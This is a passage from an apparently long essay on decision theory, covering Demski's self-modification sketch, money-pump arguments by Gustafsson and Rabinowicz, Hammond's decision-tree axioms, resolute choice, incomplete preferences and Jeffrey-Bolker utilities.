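- The agent expects at least as much from "whatever response is part of the best pair of actions" as it expects from the best pair it could name explicitly.
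- The agent is certain that the response its rule selects on its own is also the response that belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will do as a result.

The proof compares forcing a later response with leaving it open. The second assumption implies that forcing a response is worth no more than the best pair of actions the agent could name. The third implies that the agent expects at least that much value if its later self gives the response in that pair. The fourth and fifth imply that its later self will give that response if left alone. So the agent never strictly prefers to interfere, even though it may not know which response its later self will give.

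The third assumption is the hardest to accept. Suppose that, by the agent's own probabilities, forcing response A is worth 7 and forcing response B is worth 6. If the agent hasn't worked out which of them its rule will select, it might reasonably expect 6.5 from leaving the choice to its rule, and so prefer to force A. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 7 from its rule, even when it doesn't know which response the rule will select. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

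The proof also assumes an agent that assigns probabilities to its own expectations, which is hard to arrange without contradiction. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. They expect a better theorem could allow many more kinds of self-modification, but probably not all. An agent that learns from experience can't find out whether a permanent change to itself was good, because some of the consequences are always still to come.

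## What arguments for consistent preferences assume about later choices

Pettigrew tests whether an agent using a decision rule to choose among decision rules would pick that same rule. An older family of arguments tests an agent's preferences by supposing that it acts on them through several successive choices. On these arguments, the agent's preferences are irrational if it ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. That conclusion depends on how the agent makes its later choices and which choices it expects to make.

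### The money pump

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. In those cases she prefers the cup with less sugar. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so no ranking fits them.

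Suppose she would pay a cent to swap any cup for one she prefers. She starts with A, and a trader offers her C for it, then B for C, then A for B, charging a cent each time. If she considers each trade by itself, she accepts all three and has A again but three cents less, and the trader can start over.

If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can reason backwards. At the third offer she would swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and three cents less, while refusing it would leave her with C. She prefers C, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her C for a cent, which she prefers to keeping A, so she makes that trade and then stops.

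### Pumps that work despite foresight

Rabinowicz (2000) showed in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a persistent trader can defeat this reasoning. In Gustafsson's version, the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, making at most three offers in total. The agent would accept the last offer whatever she was holding.

Suppose she has swapped A for C and two offers remain. If she accepts B, she will trade it for A on the last offer. If she refuses, the trader will offer B again and she will end up with it. She prefers A to B, so she accepts. Suppose instead that she refused the first offer and still has A. She will end up with B if she accepts C now, and with C if she refuses, so she accepts. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to A, and refusing it leads to B. Because she prefers A, she accepts, makes all three trades and gets A back, three cents poorer.

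Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object that this reasoning implausibly assumes she trusts her own later rationality even after she has chosen irrationally. Suppose she expects that if she accepts C and then refuses B, she will wrongly refuse B a second time. Given that expectation, she would do best to keep C after accepting it, so accepting the first offer leads to C and refusing it leads to B. Accepting would therefore be a mistake, and because the further mistake she predicts would come only after that one, her forecast is consistent.

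Gustafsson's preferred pump avoids this problem. The agent starts with A, and the dealings end once she accepts a trade. The trader first offers to let her keep A for a cent. If she refuses, he offers her B for A, and if she refuses that, he offers her C for A. She would take C at the third offer, so at the second she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between paying a cent to keep A and ending up with B. She pays the cent, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

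Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the tree. Gustafsson therefore needs to assume only that the agent is rational, and trusts herself to be, at points she can reach without choosing irrationally. If she could reach the third offer that way, she would take C there, so refusing B at the second offer in order to get C would have been irrational. She therefore can't reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. If she could reach the second offer without doing so, she would take B there, so refusing to pay the cent at the first offer would have been irrational too.

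One might object that she can't secure A without paying at the start, because she can't make her later self refuse C. Gustafsson agrees that paying the cent seems rational given her preferences, but replies that those same preferences stop her from securing A. This reply is less convincing for Gallow's box chooser, who lost 60 dollars even though her ranking of amounts of money never changed.

All these pumps also assume that at each point only the options still open to her matter, a principle Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*. At the third offer she swaps A for C without considering what she has already refused. The online post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* asks why arguments with such restrictive assumptions should count in favour of preferences without cycles. An agent that remembered its earlier choices could refuse ever to pay for something it had at the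 start.

### Hammond's argument from decision trees

Each money pump attacks one kind of preference. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, derived a preference order and independence together, from principles about behaviour in decision trees. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the argument for a rule that recommends at least one move at every choice point. The rule has to satisfy three principles:

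- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every logically possible finite decision tree, with any outcomes at the ends of its branches.
- **Consistency in subtrees.** The rule recommends the same moves at a choice point whether a tree starts there or the point lies partway through a larger tree.
- **Consequentialism.** If two trees make the same gambles over outcomes available, the recommended moves lead to the same gambles in both, however the trees are arranged.

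A rule that follows the coffee drinker's preferences can't satisfy all three conditions. When all three cups are available at once, it has to recommend at least one. Suppose it recommends A. Another tree offers B first and, if she refuses, a choice between A and C. By consistency, she would then choose C, so no recommended path leads to A. But this tree makes the same three cups available, so by consequentialism A should be a recommended result. The same argument rules out recommending B, using a tree that offers C first, and recommending C, using a tree that offers A first.

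A similar argument yields independence. In Allais's puzzle, 66 of the 100 tickets pay the same whichever option she chooses. With the other 34, she chooses between a sure $2,400 and a gamble on $2,500. Suppose she first learns whether her ticket is one of the 66 and chooses only if it isn't. By consistency, she makes the same choice at that point whatever the 66 tickets would have paid. By consequentialism, she also makes that choice if she must choose before the draw. She must therefore choose the sure $2,400 in both versions of the puzzle or the gamble in both, as independence requires.

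Completeness follows from weaker assumptions. Hammond's rule always permits at least one option, and one gamble ranks at least as high as another if the rule permits choosing it from the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that preferences are automatically complete if they are merely dispositions to choose, since an agent must choose something. Preferences may be incomplete if they are instead judgements about which option is better.

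The three principles don't quite yield expected utility. An agent satisfies all three if it always prefers the gamble with the higher probability of the best outcome and considers the other outcomes only to break ties, but no assignment of utilities represents its preferences. Hammond therefore adds continuity. Gustafsson has no true money pump for that axiom, but he shows that some agents who violate it would pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability, which gives the trader a nearly certain profit.

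Gustafsson does have a money pump for independence, and it uses the same kind of tree as Hammond's argument. Suppose the 66 tickets pay nothing, and before the draw she prefers 33 tickets that pay 2,500 to 34 that pay 2,400, but would prefer a certain 2,400 once she knew her ticket was among the 34. She starts with the 33 tickets, and a trader offers to make them final for a dollar. If she refuses and her ticket turns out to be among the 34, he will offer her 2,400 for certain, and she will accept. Refusing therefore amounts to having the 34 tickets, so she pays the dollar to keep the 33, which she could have kept for free by refusing both offers. If she would instead choose the gamble at the later point, a trader can exploit her in the version where the 66 tickets pay 2,400.

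In later work, Hammond derives completeness, transitivity and independence from a condition he calls *prerationality*, which concerns avoiding predictably regrettable consequences. He considers this an improvement on the 1988 argument.

### Whether the past can matter

Consistency in subtrees is the assumption that an agent evaluates each later choice without regard to the past. Hammond calls it almost a tautology. An agent at a choice point faces only the rest of the tree, so an earlier recommendation has no force there. If the agent remembers that recommendation as a resolution and cares about keeping it, Hammond would include the resolution in the outcomes.

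Consequentialism is a separate assumption from consistency. The sophisticated addict satisfies consistency but violates consequentialism, because his choice depends on how the decision tree is arranged. The resolute addict satisfies consequentialism but violates consistency, because he lets his earlier plan govern his later choice. An agent that violates independence must also give up one of the two principles, even if its tastes never change.

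Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives up consistency in subtrees. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. After the toss, the losing child points out that their mother prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat away outright, and asks her to toss again. The mother replies that the child has already had a fair chance. For Machina, an agent should update yesterday's preferences to get today's, so risks already faced can still count.

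An agent like this takes the certain $2,400 if the 66 tickets would have paid $2,400, and gambles if they would have paid nothing. Since it carries out whichever plan it preferred before the draw, it has no reason to pay to avoid its later choice.

*Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* replies that examples of this kind depend on something other than attitudes to risk, such as an outside commitment or a hidden choice point. For instance, the mother may have promised to abide by the toss. Giving the treat to the loser would then break a promise, which makes it a different outcome, and her behaviour would satisfy Hammond's principles. The Allais tickets don't involve promises or fairness. Someone who knows that she didn't draw one of the 66 tickets needs some other reason to care what they would have paid, and Machina's example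 doesn't provide one.

McClennen rejects the same principle in defence of resolute choice. If a woman with the 33 tickets plans to refuse both offers and does so, she loses nothing, even though her preferences violate independence. Gustafsson replies that if she still prefers the certain 2,400 at the second offer, refusing it is irrational, because her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. If making the plan changed her preference, he argues, she avoided the loss only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticise. He adds that if she can change her preferences by making a plan, the decision tree should have included this as an option.

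A defender of McClennen can answer that the first reply assumes that a plan itself gives the agent no reason to follow it. The second reply is stronger, but it shows only that the agent can't keep the criticised preferences at that moment. She might return to them once the trader has gone.

### Incomplete preferences

Someone may be unable to rank an apple against an orange, yet not consider them equally good. Gustafsson uses small losses to distinguish such a gap in her preferences from indifference. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the orange once taking the apple also meant losing a cent, but with a gap, she still can't rank the two.

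Suppose an agent has an apple. She can keep it or move on to a second choice, where she can either take an orange instead or pay a cent to keep the apple. Her preferences permit either option at the second choice. If she moves on and then pays for the apple, she has lost a cent for nothing. But she could also take the orange, so her preferences don't force her to lose the cent.

Gustafsson constructs a pump that does force her, if she is cautious. His principle is that an agent shouldn't pass up a sure thing when doing so might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything she prefers. She again starts with the apple, and accepting any offer ends the dealings. The trader makes four offers in turn:

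1. Keep the apple for one cent.
2. Keep the apple for two cents.
3. Swap the apple for an orange.
4. Swap the apple for an orange and pay one cent.

At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse. At the third, she would therefore accept, because accepting guarantees her the orange, while refusing might leave her with an orange for a cent and can't lead to anything she prefers to the orange. At the second, she can't rank the apple for two cents against the orange she would otherwise get, so she might take either. At the first, she therefore pays the cent, because refusing might leave her with the apple for two cents and can't lead to anything she prefers to the apple for one cent.

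She needn't pay if she can rely on a rule for these later choices. For example, she could resolve never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. After refusing to pay one cent for the apple, she would not pay two, and after refusing the orange, she would not pay a cent for it. She would end up with the apple or the orange and lose nothing. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen have defended rules of this kind.

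Gustafsson answers that the rule violates decision-tree separability, because it makes her later choice depend on options that are no longer available. He also argues that she should be cautious even if she is certain what she will do. Paying a cent to keep an apple after passing up a free one is irrational, so at least one of the two choices must be irrational. The second isn't, because the free apple is gone by then, so the first must be. He holds that this can't depend on what she actually does later.

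This reply is weaker here than against the resolute smoker, because he has to act against his current ranking, whereas her rule only selects among options that her preferences already permit. Hammond's couple chose their house in the same way, by remembering their plan. However, under this rule her choice between the same two options can depend on her past, which violates Hammond's consistency principle.

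Whether this escape works matters because Gustafsson uses completeness as a premise in his arguments for transitivity and for the version of independence that expected utility theory needs. His arguments against cycles of strict preference and for a weaker version of independence don't use it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in asking only that an agent *could* complete its preferences without violating the other requirements. The woman with the apple passes this test, because she could rank the orange above both versions of the apple, below both or between them. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* mentions that the question also has practical interest, because some proposals for artificial agents that don't resist shutdown rely on incomplete preferences.

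### Agents that want to be steady

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, asks by what standard the exploited agent has done badly. Instrumental rationality means taking the best means to one's ends, which decision theorists usually identify with preferences over outcomes. Thoma argues that the money pump fails by this standard. Whichever cup the coffee drinker ends up with, she prefers another, so ending up with a less preferred cup can't by itself show that she made a mistake. The loss seems irrational because she wants to keep her money, and this desire is more basic than her preferences among complete outcomes.

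Judged by an agent's basic desires, being exploited is often irrational, but she can avoid it without giving up her cyclic preferences. She could act against them at a crucial moment, or change them for as long as the trader is there. Her desires may also fit several patterns of preference equally well. Thoma finds these ways of avoiding exploitation objectionable only for an agent who wants her dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. Such an agent has a reason to avoid cycles and, by a similar argument, to satisfy the independence-like requirement that expected utility theory imposes under uncertainty. Instrumental rationality is more permissive for other agents.

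Gustafsson's argument does not allow such a condition. He assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent to be irrational in some possible one, so it doesn't matter whether she will ever meet a trader. On Thoma's view, it matters what the agent wants. Stability is useful to many agents, because backward induction requires them to predict their own later choices, and steady dispositions are easier to predict. But this is a practical benefit, and an agent could reasonably give up some of it for something else she values.

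### Writing the choice into the outcome

The coffee drinker could also deny that the pump describes her outcomes correctly. She might prefer A for a cent to B, but prefer B to "A for a cent *when I could have kept A for nothing*". She would then refuse the trader's first offer. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) examines redefining outcomes in this way as a defence of expected utility against Allais's puzzle and against Daniel Ellsberg's, in which people avoid bets with unknown probabilities.

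Redescribing outcomes needs some limit, since it could otherwise excuse anything, but Sen's cases show why a complete ban would be too strict. In one, a guest would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would leave if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. The guest learns something about the host from that offer, and "tea with someone who keeps cocaine" describes the outcome without mentioning the guest's own choice. The case of the guest who declines the last biscuit is different, because an accurate description of her outcome has to mention what she could have chosen.

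John Broome proposed that outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He also holds that a fully described option is equally desirable whatever the agent compares it with. If the context changes the option, the description should record the change; otherwise, transitivity has to hold.

Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. The cycle disappears if staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, because staying at home then counts as two different outcomes. His ranking from best to worst is "home, having turned down Rome", Rome, mountaineering, and "home, having turned down mountaineering".

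But if he also prefers mountaineering to "home, having turned down Rome", the cycle returns. He can never face this choice, because if mountaineering is available, Rome isn't his only alternative. No trader could therefore exploit the preference. Gustafsson replies that the man may reasonably care about cowardice but not about which alternative he turned down in itself. "Home, having turned down Rome" is therefore just "home, without being a coward", and he could face a choice between that and mountaineering, for example if an injured ankle gave him a good reason to stay.

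By the same principle, Gustafsson would not let the coffee drinker distinguish A for a cent from "A for a cent when I could have kept A". With this limit, the consistency requirement again rules out some behaviour, but the limit depends on a prior judgement about what it is reasonable to care about. Someone who thinks it reasonable to care about forgone opportunities will accept a finer description of the outcomes, and will therefore accept more kinds of behaviour as consistent.

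Hammond is willing to expand the description of outcomes until it includes everything relevant. Sen agreed that a broad view of consequences is helpful, but thought that even then, judging an act entirely by the goodness of its consequences could leave something out. Hammond replies that whatever is left out can be added to the description too. He concedes that this makes consequentialism a tautology until someone specifies the relevant consequences, and he would rather argue about which consequences should count.

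The expansion also creates a problem for his own theorem. Unrestricted domain allows any outcome at the end of any branch, but "nothing, after refusing a sure 2,400 dollars" can't end a branch on which nobody offered the agent 2,400 dollars. The more an outcome records about the agent's choices, the fewer trees can contain it, and the proofs of ordering and independence rely on moving outcomes freely from one tree to another. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi 2008) uses anticipated regret as a minimal case for studying how far choices can depend on forgone opportunities and still be consistent over time.

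### Preferences over preferences

Instead of adding remarks about choice to an outcome, one can rank acts of choosing directly. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, describes an act of choosing as a pair (x, A), where x is the option chosen and A is the menu. Its value is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

Here v measures how good each option is by the agent's ideal ranking, and r(A) is an option on the menu used as the standard of comparison. If the menu has only one option, that option is its own standard, so the act has the value 0.

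Suppose a man thinks he should ideally prefer coffee to beer, and v is 6 for coffee and 2 for beer. If he judges himself against the best option, choosing coffee is worth 0 and beer −4. He can feel guilt but not pride, so he would be at least as content with no choice. If he judges himself against the worst option, choosing coffee is worth 4 and beer 0, so he welcomes the choice.

Ji's main result concerns agents whose standard depends on both an ideal ranking and the ranking they expect themselves to follow. Suppose someone divides money with a stranger, expects to be selfish and thinks he should be fair. If v is 6 for the fair division and 1 for the selfish one, choosing the fair one is worth 5. If a third division gives both people more than either of the others and has a v of 8, it is best by both rankings and becomes the standard. Choosing it is then worth 0, because he gets no pride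 from such an obvious choice. If he cares enough about the act of choosing, he would rather not have the best outcome available.

This violates menu independence if one looks only at the divisions of money. But the value of each pair is fixed before he chooses, so he can rank the pairs without circularity. The ranking could become circular if what he expected of himself depended on what he actually chose, because once he expected to be fair, choosing the fair division would no longer make him proud.

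In *Universal recursive preference structures*, Pivato (2024) considers agents that rank their own preferences and might choose among them. A first-order preference ranks outcomes, a second-order preference ranks first-order preferences, and a third-order preference would have to justify the second-order one. If autonomy requires an agent to choose its preferences at every level, there must be infinitely many levels.

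Pivato argues that the levels can't be separate either. Suppose Scott prefers scotch to bourbon and Bob prefers bourbon to scotch. An agent might rank having Scott's tastes and a glass of scotch first, Bob's tastes and bourbon second, Bob's tastes and scotch third, and Scott's tastes and bourbon last. The agent is ranking pairs of a drink and a taste, and a ranking of tastes alone would leave out whether each taste is satisfied. The next level has to rank triples of a drink, a taste and a ranking of such pairs. With two drinks and no ties, there are two tastes, four pairs, 24 rankings of the pairs and 96 triples. The outcomes at each level contain the rankings from the levels below, so an outcome that included all the agent's attitudes would have to contain the whole sequence of rankings.

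### Preferences without complete outcomes

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, questions whether a theory of consistent preferences needs complete outcomes. He criticizes a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete physical states of the world, its utility function assigns a number to each state, and a program could compute that number. An agent that cared about beauty would then need a function that detects beauty in an arrangement of particles.

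Demski's alternative starts from the framework of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and values to propositions. A proposition can be about anything the agent can think about, including its own acts. No proposition has to describe the world completely, and the framework's axioms assume that the agent could always add more detail.

The values have to satisfy an averaging rule. If X and Y can't both be true, and at least one has a positive probability, then

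U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

In "take 6 or wait", suppose the agent gives probability 0.3 to "I wait and take B", which it values at 10, and 0.2 to "I wait and take C", which it values at 4. The value of "I wait" must be (3 + 0.8)/0.5 = 7.6, so the agent prefers waiting to taking the 6. The 10 can itself be an average rather than the value of a complete outcome. If "I wait and take B" is worth 8 with rain (probability 0.1) and 11 without (probability 0.2), the average is (0.8 + 2.2)/0.3 = 10. The agent could keep dividing each case without ever reaching a final description, and its preferences would be consistent as long as the averages agreed.

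The framework also allows preferences that no program could compute from a complete history. In Demski's version of the button problem, pressing the button on any day is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads the history day by day can never confirm that the button stays unpressed forever. But an agent can assign a probability to ever pressing the button and lower it each day it doesn't. If it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it never will, 1/4 that it will on the first day, 1/8 on the second and so on, its expected value falls from 0 to about −3.3 after one day without pressing and to −6 after two. Since pressing is worth 10, the agent presses at once.

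Demski would go further and replace the axioms with the standard for logical inductors, so that an agent may revise its expectations in any way that traders can't easily exploit. He admits that if waiting has some real benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button for ever while holding the coherent but false belief that it will eventually press it.

A reviewer of Demski's post agrees that agents shouldn't need to define their values in terms of fundamental physics, but doubts that the framework solves this problem. It doesn't specify what language the propositions belong to or how the agent should revise the values it assigns to them as it learns. A utility function could also apply to everyday descriptions of the world and leave the physics to the agent's beliefs. The reviewer sees little need for utilities that no program can compute, partly because an agent with them may have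 no best policy.

The reviewer also objects that the probabilities may be as hard to compute as the utilities. Suppose someone will press the button on day *n* if a randomly chosen program stops after *n* steps. One can compute the probability of any finite series of days. But no program can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed, because that is the probability that a random program eventually stops. Demski's agent would then have to estimate the value of its situation, with no guarantee that its estimates ever become accurate.

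The framework also requires the agent to assign probabilities to its own acts while choosing among them, which Levi and Spohn wanted to avoid. If the agent is certain that it won't wait, the averaging rule gives 0/0 for the value of waiting, as the conditional probability did in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can then consistently assign waiting any value, including one low enough to justify not waiting.
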